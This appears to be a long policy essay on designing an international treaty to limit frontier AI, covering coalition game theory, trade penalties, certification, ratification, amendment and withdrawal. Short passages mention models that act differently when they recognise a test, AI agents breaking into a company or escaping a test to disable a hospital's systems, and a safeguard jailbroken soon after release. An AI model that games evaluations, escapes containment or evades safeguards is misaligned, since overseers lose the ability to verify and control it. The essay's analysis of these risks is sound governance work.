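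The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan matter because they make chips, memory or chipmaking equipment, which gives them influence over every buyer. Taiwan matters even more, but it isn't a member of the United Nations, and China would refuse to sign anything that treated it as a state. Negotiators have worked around this problem before. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and takes part in a Pacific fisheries commission as a "fishing entity". An AI treaty could use a similar label to bring Taiwanese factories into a chip registry, if Beijing agreed.

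A treaty that countries such as India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria had helped to write would be easier to defend as fair. These countries can't stop a frontier training run today, but more of them will be able to build dangerous models as older capabilities become cheaper.

| | Deal between the United States and China | Club of perhaps 10 to 15 states | Universal treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Nearly all leading developers | Also the chip supply and most large data centres | Also places that might shelter developers later |
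| Speed | Fastest, if both leaders want it | Slower | Slowest |
| Main weakness | Data centres elsewhere are outside it, and other governments have no say | Outsiders may see it as a cartel | Governments would probably agree only on weak terms |

The texts of the summits since Bletchley covered severe risks less and less as more states joined, which is a reason not to start with everyone. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) recommend considering a small group that expands over time. They think this could also help wider negotiations, because states holding out for better terms would know the others had an alternative.

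### Why self-enforcing treaties tend to stay small

There is no world government to force a state to join a treaty or keep it in one. In a 1994 article, Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in an environmental agreement purely out of self-interest. The simplest version of his answer uses the earlier model of safety effort, but with identical countries. Each unit of effort by any country is worth b to every country, including the one that makes it, and an effort of q costs q²/2.

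A country outside the agreement weighs only its own benefit, so it supplies an effort of b. Members of a group of k countries choose what is best for the group. Each counts the benefit to all k members and supplies kb. With N countries in the world, total effort is k²b + (N − k)b, and subtracting costs gives these payoffs:

- each member gets b²(k²/2 − k + N)
- each outsider gets b²(k² − k + N − ½)

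If a member leaves, it becomes an outsider to a group of k − 1, and its payoff is b²(k² − 3k + N + 3/2). Staying is at least as good only if k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0. So no more than three countries will stay in, however many there are.

| Members, out of ten countries | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5b² |
| 3 | 11.5b² | 15.5b² |
| 9 | 41.5b² | 81.5b² |
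| 10 | 50b² | – |

All ten countries would be far better off with full cooperation than with none. But a country that left would save 49.5b² in costs and lose only 18b² in benefits, a net gain of 31.5b². Half of the lost benefits would come from its own reduced effort, and half from the other nine each doing slightly less. A group of three is just stable, because a member that left would save exactly as much as it lost, but such a group achieves only about 12% of the improvement that full cooperation would bring.

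If members can exclude outsiders from something valuable, such as trade, and an outsider loses t as a result, a group of k countries is stable when t is at least b²(k − 1)(k − 3)/2. That is 4b² for five members, 31.5b² for ten and 161.5b² for twenty. With ten members, the required loss is more than three quarters of what each of them gains from the agreement (40.5b²), so a small penalty would not be enough.

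The stable number of three depends on the assumptions that countries are identical, decide once and can see what the others do, and that the remaining members respond to a departure only by reducing their own efforts slightly. The number can be larger with other cost and benefit functions, though in Barrett's analysis large groups tend to hold together only when countries gain little by cooperating.

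Frontier AI differs from this model in ways that make cooperation both easier and harder. Very few states can train the most dangerous models, so a stable group of two or three might include most of those that matter. And when one careless developer can undo everyone's protection, a state gains much less by leaving and free-riding, because that protection may disappear. But rivalry makes cooperation harder, because besides saving money, as it would by leaving a climate agreement, a country that leaves an AI agreement may gain a military or commercial lead over those who stay. If that lead is worth r, the exclusion penalty for a group of ten has to be at least 31.5b² + r. For the United States or China, r could easily be the larger term.

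### What the Montreal Protocol did differently

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties had to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted trade in some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could therefore expect to lose suppliers and export markets as others joined.

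Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help.

The model may explain why the money had to be combined with trade measures. Suppose three of the ten countries belong to an agreement and want a fourth to join. Joining would leave the fourth country worse off by 1.5b², but the original three would gain 2.5b² each, so they could easily compensate it. In the larger group, however, each of the original three would do better by leaving and letting the others pay. Payments can persuade a reluctant country to join, but the agreement needs another way to stop the paying countries from leaving.

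Companies could also replace the ozone-depleting chemicals at a tolerable cost, so members gave up little by refusing to trade in them. Nobody can yet offer a country a frontier model that is just as capable and known to be safe. An AI treaty would require a bigger sacrifice, so it would need larger rewards or penalties.

### Access to chips and models

Advanced chips look like the obvious reward for joining and complying. A handful of companies make them, nearly every country wants them, and exporters can withhold future deliveries from a state that breaks its promises. The United States could, for example, offer Malaysia routine export licences in return for registering chips and admitting inspectors.

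China is a harder case. The model depends on the difference between how members treat one another and how they treat outsiders, so if Washington intends to deny China its best chips whether or not China signs a safety agreement, t is zero, however painful the controls are. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the best chip China can buy under licence. He also described a "paucity of orders" for it as Chinese companies build up their own supply. The offer of an H200 is evidently not worth much to Beijing, and better American chips will also become less attractive as Chinese ones improve.

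An American president could still offer more. HeadTopics reports that Trump suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. That would be a commercial concession unrelated to safety. If he tied the sales to inspections, they would give China a reason to comply, but also more hardware to train AI with, so the agreement would have to provide for tracking the chips after delivery.

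China can also threaten to cut off supplies in return. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes the approaching end of that suspension as a test of Beijing's restraint. A state that can retaliate this way is much less vulnerable to exclusion than Barrett's outsiders, who lose t and cannot retaliate.

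For most other countries, access to models may matter more than chips. A treaty could promise members early use of defensive cyber tools, cheaper access for public hospitals, or a share of the profits from AI. Promises of later benefits are hard to rely on, because a country with overwhelmingly better technology could break them. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about AI agents and international agreements, lists the difficulty of enforcing benefit-sharing promises over time among the obstacles to a treaty. Benefits delivered at the start would be more convincing than a share of future wealth. For instance, a developing country could get a working data centre when it joined and more chips each year that both sides complied.

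### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, propose a full enforcement system based on market access. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum safety standards, check whether each country's regulator applied them properly, and certify the country as a whole. National regulators would still deal with companies, so a frontier developer wouldn't have to open its files to foreign officials. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

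Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. Most importantly, passing these bans into law could be a condition of certification. Each state would normally prefer that others bear the cost of imposing sanctions. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would put its own certificate at risk, so states could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. In Barrett's terms, the rule makes t both larger and more credible.

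The proposal borrows from international bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime. The Financial Action Task Force, which covers financial crime, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. It can't fine anyone, but banks treat listed countries with more suspicion. The United Arab Emirates was on the task force's "grey list" from 2022 until 2024 and tightened its enforcement to get off it.

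The import ban looks much less practical now than it did in 2023. Companies use AI to write software, design parts and answer customers, so an uncertified model could have contributed to nearly any product. A customs officer couldn't tell, for example, whether a pump was designed with one. A ban limited to AI services, cloud computing and chips would be far easier to apply and would still hurt the states it targeted.

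Certification also works better on countries that depend on the leading AI powers than on those powers themselves. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, the other members would have to give up American models and cloud services. Few would do so, because it would probably hurt them more than the United States. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI because they expect military arms control to be slower. That makes their system easier to join but leaves the military loophole open. Certification could plausibly raise standards across dozens of countries once Washington and Beijing had agreed by other means on what they would both accept.

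### Sanctions and the Security Council

Weapons treaties often let members report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can order every country to cut off trade or freeze assets, and can authorise force. Each of these decisions needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions. A permanent member accused of a secret training run could therefore veto sanctions against itself.

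Even against weaker states, the UN Security Council can be slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council didn't impose its main sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb. Support for sanctions can also fade. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. A three-year delay would be too long for enforcing a compute limit, because a large training run takes about 100 days. If a small state were caught hosting a hidden data centre, automatically halting its chip deliveries would be quicker and wouldn't require the Council to act.

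The main penalty for cheating between the United States and China would be retaliation. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats gets 4 points once instead of 3, but only 1 point in each later round if the other state responds by racing too. A state gains nothing overall by cheating if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Much of arms control works this way, without a court. But this assumes that there will be many rounds. If one successful cheat could bring a permanent lead or cause a catastrophe, the threat of later retaliation would deter very little.

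Retaliation can also endanger everyone if it leads to more unsafe AI. It would make more sense to start with penalties outside the agreement's subject, such as tariffs or the loss of chip licences, and to drop the safety rules only as a last resort.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* instead proposes that states build compliance into the AI they use. A treaty-following agent would normally carry out its government's instructions but refuse any action that violated a designated treaty. If two states had promised not to attack each other's power grids, for example, an agent ordered to break into a grid operator's network would refuse. Neither government would have to let the other read all its agents' instructions, which might make some agreements less intrusive.

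The article presents this as a possibility that still faces technical, legal and political obstacles. Agents would have to interpret vague treaty language, perhaps by the rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. States would also have to settle whether they were legally responsible for what their agents did. The article argues that states should be responsible, and that agents don't need legal personhood.

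It is harder to show the other side that every relevant agent has this restriction. A government could show inspectors a well-behaved agent and keep another without the restriction, and current models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies, and it can't stop a forbidden training run, because human engineers could start one themselves. It might eventually help with limits on use, such as a ban on certain cyberattacks, but the first treaty shouldn't depend on it.

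### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. They put few of the results in writing.

| Meeting | In writing | Only described afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI (Chinese foreign ministry) | – |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (White House fact sheet) | – |
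| Shenzhen, 19 November | More cooperation on AI, and a plan for stable relations (Chinese account) | Humans must be involved in military decisions (Bessent); "joint guardrails" (Trump) |

After the Beijing visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced the dialogue in two sentences, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The September fact sheet added, as Berkowitz (2026) explains in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two sides would discuss the "risks and benefits" of what Trump prefers to call super intelligence, or SI, meet again by November, and set up a channel for SI incidents. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American company during a test, as OpenAI's did in July,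 Beijing would have no stated duty to notify Washington.

On 10 November Bessent said in prepared remarks that he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would be a useful step towards accepting each other's evaluations, but his remarks don't commit either country to it.

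The Shenzhen meeting took place during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit of 18 and 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. NDTV reported the next day that, according to China, both sides had pledged more cooperation on AI, and that the United States hadn't yet published its own account.

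The most specific result of the talks came from a television interview on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, confirms that no written statement from the talks included this. Such an agreement would go further than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons. But the first part of Bessent's description covers any military decision while the second covers only major actions, and nobody has defined "major" or said what a human would have to do. Without an agreed text, an official's recollection on television is very weak evidence of a legal commitment.

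Trump, Xi and President Putin issued a joint declaration on nuclear war on the same trip, so the leaders were able to agree on a written statement. The summary of the declaration in Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), from Russian state media, does not mention AI.

#### Washington's position

In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. Yet after the summit he said that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). These statements are compatible if he objects to an international body with power over American companies but would accept a modest deal with China.

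His government's approach to the G20, a forum of large economies, fits that reading. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Canada signalled it would argue for more attention to trust and safety. Bessent has also been clear that cooperation won't end the race. "We must stay ahead," he told CNBC, and he called America's lead the best defence against Chinese models.

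#### Beijing's position

China speaks much more favourably of international rules. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. These initiatives emphasise development and wider access to AI, which matter to the countries that join, but they also give Beijing a central role. China hasn't publicly offered to cap its own training runs or admit foreign inspectors.

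China also treats American chip controls as part of the problem. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, days before Xi called for cooperation on safety. Each government therefore wants something that the other considers too great an advantage to give up. A first agreement would be more plausible if it set that dispute aside and instead defined, for instance, which incidents the two sides must report and how soon.

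### The middle powers and the fear of a duopoly

Governments outside this relationship worry that two countries will write the rules for everyone. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, calls the channel a private room that the other 191 members of the United Nations can neither see into nor use. It also compares the channel with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident was.

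The complaint is fair, but a private channel may still be the quickest way for the two governments to avoid a dangerous misunderstanding. The risk to other countries comes later, if definitions made for that channel become the basis for a general treaty. Something like this happened with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts, and other countries then bargained for stronger promises on peaceful nuclear technology and a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The treaty included both, but many of those countries have complained ever since that the nuclear powers ignored their duty to negotiate.

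The Tribune urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing settle the terms. India has kept its options open. It belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, but has stayed out of WAICO and wasn't among the first countries to sign the Call for Control. Middle powers have some leverage if they act together. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that they could require AI agents to meet certain standards before entering their markets, and both American and Chinese companies want customers there.

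The G20 includes most of these governments and the two main powers. Its leaders meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort near Miami, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), so there is no outcome yet in early December. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) lists the summit's three main themes as AI, deregulation and energy. Britain holds the next presidency. In *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Britain plans to use the position to seek a global agreement on AI and presents itself as an honest broker.

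## How the agreement would be adopted, run, changed and ended

The G20 is only a discussion forum, so a deal that Britain brokered there would be another political declaration until governments wrote it into a treaty. That process has several steps, and treaties have failed at each. Governments would first agree on a mandate, which sets the subject of the talks and often a deadline. Negotiators would then write and adopt a text, and states would sign it and ratify it under their own constitutions. The treaty would enter into force once enough states had ratified it, including any whose ratification the text required.

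### Choosing a forum

A forum's voting rule can decide whether a treaty text is adopted at all. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, works by consensus, which let India block the draft in August 1996. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3. The vote didn't bind India, which still hasn't signed.

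Supporters of a ban on landmines gave up on consensus talks. Canada invited willing governments to Ottawa in October 1996, and they signed a treaty 14 months later. The United States, China and Russia stayed out. An AI treaty made the same way could easily lose the United States and China, the two countries it needs most.

A forum that includes every country is slow to reach agreement. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July 2026 that agreement among its 193 members was "almost impossible". The UN began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013 and still has no treaty on them. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview by Goldberg, covers a recent setback in those talks.

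Trade talks show a similar pattern. *Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?*, by Peter Cihon and colleagues, compares two rounds of tariff talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later round also covered harder subjects, so the number of parties doesn't explain all of the delay.

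The quickest route would probably be a short agreement between Washington and Beijing that other states could join. Lee, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, regards their planned incident channel as perhaps the minimum common ground available while a global agreement takes years. Other governments needn't wait for the US and China. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), want middle powers to prepare common red lines for the Geneva summit in June 2027. That summit could agree on a mandate even if a finished treaty was still far off.

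### Which ratifications should count

Negotiators also have to decide how many states, or which ones, must ratify before the treaty takes effect.

| Treaty | Needed for entry into force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Any 40 states | In force in 1999, without the United States, China or Russia |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | In force in 1970 |
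| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions | In force in 2005, without the United States |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 states with 55% of world emissions | In force in 2016 |

The nuclear test ban treaty can't enter into force until 44 listed states, all of which had nuclear reactors, ratify it. The rule was meant to include every state capable of building a bomb, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China has signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Nine of the 44 ratifications are now missing. The treaty's preparatory commission has still built most of the monitoring network and detected North Korea's tests, but it can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force.

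A simple count of ratifications has the opposite weakness, because forty states with no frontier developers could bring an AI treaty into force without affecting any large training run.

Negotiators might instead copy the climate treaties and count shares of computing power. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States has about 72%, China 10% and everyone else 18%. If the treaty required ratification by states with 75% of the total, it couldn't start without the United States but could start without China, because the other states hold 90%. Only a threshold above 90% would make China indispensable, and at that level a few smaller holders could also block the treaty together. It would be simpler to follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty and require ratification by the United States, China and, say, eight others. Both countries would have a veto, but an agreement to limit frontier training would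 achieve little if either stayed out.

### How governments would approve it

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present consent. If all 100 vote, 34 can stop it. The Democrats are well short of two thirds, so a treaty would need many Republican votes.

American presidents make most international agreements without a Senate-approved treaty. Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did for the 1972 interim agreement limiting American and Soviet missiles. The president can also make an executive agreement alone, on matters already within presidential powers. In 1971, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and the agreement took effect the day they signed it. A promise to tell Beijing about AI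 incidents could take effect the same way. But a president acting alone can't create new legal duties for companies. An American law on arms control also requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any significant limit on the country's armaments, so a cap on training that covered military models would probably need one or the other.

The choice of route also affects what negotiators write. Cihon and colleagues say the Paris Agreement contains few legal obligations because its negotiators wanted the United States to be able to join without Senate approval. The United States joined, left, rejoined and left again. Senate approval wouldn't necessarily have prevented the withdrawals, because in practice it is much harder for the United States to enter a treaty than to leave one. President Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate, which had approved it 30 years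 earlier.

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, though the Communist Party's leaders would have settled the matter beforehand. The European Union's member governments approve its treaties together, usually with the European Parliament's consent. If a treaty also covers powers the members have kept, such as national security, each member normally has to ratify it too. The British government must put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which the House of Commons can vote to delay ratification. Parliament would also have to pass an act before the treaty could impose duties on Google DeepMind.

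### How a treaty duty reaches states and cities

In a federation, national legislators may not be free to do everything a treaty requires. Courts settled in 1937 that Canada's Parliament can't use a treaty to legislate on subjects that belong to the provinces. The US Congress has more freedom because of *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Lower courts had struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds, reasoning that wildlife belonged to the states. The government then made a treaty with Britain about birds that fly between the United States and Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld that law, rejecting Missouri's argument that the treaty couldn't give Congress a power it had previously lacked.

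Congress would hardly need this precedent for frontier AI, because selling a model across the country is plainly interstate commerce. But it would need to pass a law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans, most of whom the police hadn't told of their right to contact their consulate. President Bush instructed state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas, because Congress hadn't made the judgment enforceable under US law. Texas executed José Medellín that summer, and the United States broke its international obligation. If an AI treaty relied on a president's order in the same way, California could ignore it.

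The law would also have to be clear about what it covers. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors used the law that carries out the chemical weapons treaty against a woman who spread irritant chemicals on the door, car and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The court overturned the conviction because Congress hadn't clearly shown that it wanted to turn local assaults into federal crimes. If an AI law banned "dangerous systems" in general terms, courts might likewise overturn the conviction of a small company or a student.

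Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme. It can override California's incident-reporting rule, leave it in place, or offer the state incentives to cooperate. Incident reporting is a good example of a duty that local, national and international bodies could share.

| Level | Part in reporting an incident |
|---|---|
| International secretariat | Keeps one definition and one form; passes reports to every party |
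| Nation or European Union | Makes developers report within 72 hours; fines those that don't; decides which details are secret |
| American state | Receives a copy; enforces any stricter deadline of its own; protects whistleblowers |
| City or county | Runs the emergency response; reports damage to hospitals, water and power |

Suppose AI agents escape from a test in San Francisco and shut down a hospital's computers in Nairobi. The hospital would report the incident to the Kenyan authorities, while the developer would send one report to the US federal government and a copy to the California government. The treaty would require the federal government to warn Kenya. California law already requires the developer to report some incidents, but nobody currently has to tell Kenya. This international duty is small and doesn't require state or national governments to give up anything they do now.

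### Who would run the agreement

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by eleven authors, some of them from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sorts the possible institutions by function. Two of its four models could run an agreement: a commission that builds scientific consensus, and an organisation that sets standards and perhaps monitors compliance. The other two would spread access to AI and carry out safety research. The options for monitoring range from self-reporting, through checks on national regulators, to inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

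| Design | Existing model | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with protocols | Ozone treaties | Lets states start before they agree on details | The details may never come |
| Agency with inspectors | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Can check a particular data centre | Governments must admit foreigners to sensitive sites |
| Body that certifies national regulators | International Civil Aviation Organization | Needs few staff and leaves companies to their own governments | Depends on honest national regulators |
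| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Gives all parties the same evidence | Can't make anyone act on it |

The case for a framework convention rests heavily on the ozone agreements, where binding limits followed within two years. Climate negotiators used the same design in 1992, but their first binding targets took effect 13 years later. A framework on frontier AI that imposed no duties at first could easily face a similar delay, since companies and governments would still disagree about the limits, as they do now.

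Belfield sees only a difference of degree between an agency that inspects projects and a body that certifies countries. The agency he proposes would start with tests by national safety institutes, turn their shared methods into standards, check what companies publish, and only later pilot audits of data centres. He points out that the IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Starting gradually makes it easier for governments to join, but it suits reporting and testing much better than a compute cap, which inspectors would have to verify from the first day.

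Belfield argues that tests of new models would supply the evidence governments need to agree on AI's dangers, in reply to critics who say they don't agree on these as they once did on nuclear dangers. Tests have supplied some evidence, but the United States declined to back the 2026 edition of Bengio's report, so evidence alone may not produce agreement. Ho and colleagues were already worried that politics would affect a scientific commission, particularly because there is little research on advanced AI. By comparison, the 234 scientists who wrote a recent climate assessment drew on some 14,000 papers.

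Cihon and colleagues find that centralising governance in one body prevents some harmful contradictions between policies. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments didn't agree to phase those down until 2016. AI bodies could also work against each other, for example if one gave poorer countries advanced chips while another tried to limit how many chips could train a model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that overlapping forums could make it harder to agree on standards, and there are more of these forums now than in 2024.

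But lobbyists can focus their efforts on a single organisation, and states that have built a bad one may keep it for decades. Cihon and colleagues say this could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". A reasonable compromise would be a treaty body that dealt only with frontier training and serious incidents, which would limit the damage to those two areas if it failed. It could use the existing UN panel for science and the safety institutes for tests.

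### Changing a limit without a new treaty

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP restricts developers less as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year and a new limit took about eight years to ratify, as long as the Kyoto Protocol took to enter into force, a developer would need about 6,600 times less compute for the same result by the time the new limit applied.

Shipping law had a milder version of this problem. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment needed acceptance from two thirds of the parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect. Under the 1974 convention, amendments to most technical rules take effect on a set date unless the objectors make up more than a third of the parties or have at least half of the world's merchant fleet. This procedure, called tacit acceptance, normally takes at least 18 months, during which algorithms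 would improve about fivefold at the same rate.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can act faster on chemicals it already covers, by tightening the schedule through an "adjustment" that binds every party six months after formal notice. They try for consensus, and otherwise need a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each state ratifies. Algorithms would improve by a factor of about 1.7 in the six months before an adjustment took effect.

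The Montreal method suits a compute cap better than the shipping method, partly because it is quicker. A state that objects to a shipping amendment isn't bound by it, and one exempt state could undo a compute cap for everybody. The United States could also block any change alone if the shipping rule on fleets were applied to computing power.

The United States and China would surely insist on a veto over adjustments as well. Negotiators could make a veto less damaging by writing the reductions into the treaty, so that the cap fell by two thirds every year unless the parties agreed to stop the reductions. A state that refused to vote would then leave the schedule running instead of freezing an outdated limit. The schedule would need a floor, though, because inspectors can't find very small training runs.

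In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a US federal appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties weren't law that American courts could enforce, partly because Congress would otherwise be handing its powers to an international body. But Congress had already told the Environmental Protection Agency in 1990 to speed up its phase-out schedule if the protocol's became stricter. A law carrying out an AI treaty would need a similar instruction.

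### When to relax the limits

Most people who want to limit AI development don't want to limit it forever. Finke examined how a treaty could decide when to raise a compute cap. He looked at nine agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specified a condition for ending the agreement entirely, such as reaching its goal. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

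Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria. Accuracy, which he gives the most weight, is how well the condition tracks whether AI has become safer, even when companies try to game it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. The other two criteria are how much freedom the condition leaves to states and whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully. The grades below are his own judgements, not measurements.

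| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Companies can prepare to race on the day the limit ends |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | A calm period under limits says little about what would follow |
| One global AI project | Medium | High | States would have to cooperate more closely than ever before |
| Progress in safety and resilience | High | Medium | Experts disagree about what would be enough |

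The last condition fits the treaty's purpose best, but a convincing test result can turn out to be wrong. Finke describes a safeguard that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours without any of them getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the system to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke recommends imposing the limits at once and writing the condition later, because nobody can yet write a good one. A new organisation would have five years to propose a condition covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the condition, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

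This plan is better than a framework convention with no limits, but its default is risky because a government that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposal and refuse an extension. The Non-Proliferation Treaty handled this better by letting a majority of its parties extend it after 25 years, and in 1995 they made it permanent. An AI treaty could likewise let a large majority extend the limits, although the United States and China might not sign if others could outvote them. Five years is also a long time to leave a cap unchanged, because it would in effect loosen as algorithms improved.

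### Leaving the agreement

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally lets a state leave only if every party consents, or if the parties intended or implied a right to leave. A state can also point to a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That seems doubtful, because the parties must not have foreseen the change, and negotiators of an AI treaty would foresee this one.

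Most treaties set a notice period for withdrawal, and many arms control treaties also require a withdrawing state to name the "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests.

| Treaty | Notice | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan, in 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea, though many states dispute it |
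| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | One year, after an initial three | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | One year | Nobody |

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six that Finke gives. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. When it left in 2003, it claimed that it had to give only the one remaining day's notice.

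For AI, Finke recommends four months. He imagines an outsider that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members should be free to respond before it catches up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, while the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows twelve. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

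With a four-month notice period, a member's ability to keep up with the outsider depends heavily on early detection. Suppose the outsider starts building on 1 January, finishes on 1 May and trains for 100 days, until 9 August. A member that gave notice on 1 January could start its own run on 1 May, level with the outsider. If it didn't detect the site until 1 March, it couldn't start until 1 July, and with the same number of chips it would finish two months late. With two and a half times as many chips, it would need only 40 days and finish on 10 August. Four months is therefore about right for a member with spare chips and good satellites.

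The figure depends on the size of the cap. Few existing buildings could supply the power for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but an outsider could install the few hundred chips for a run just above 10²⁴ in an existing, ordinary data centre. Construction time would then give the members no warning. Finke accepts that his estimate would change if the smallest restricted site became easier to build.

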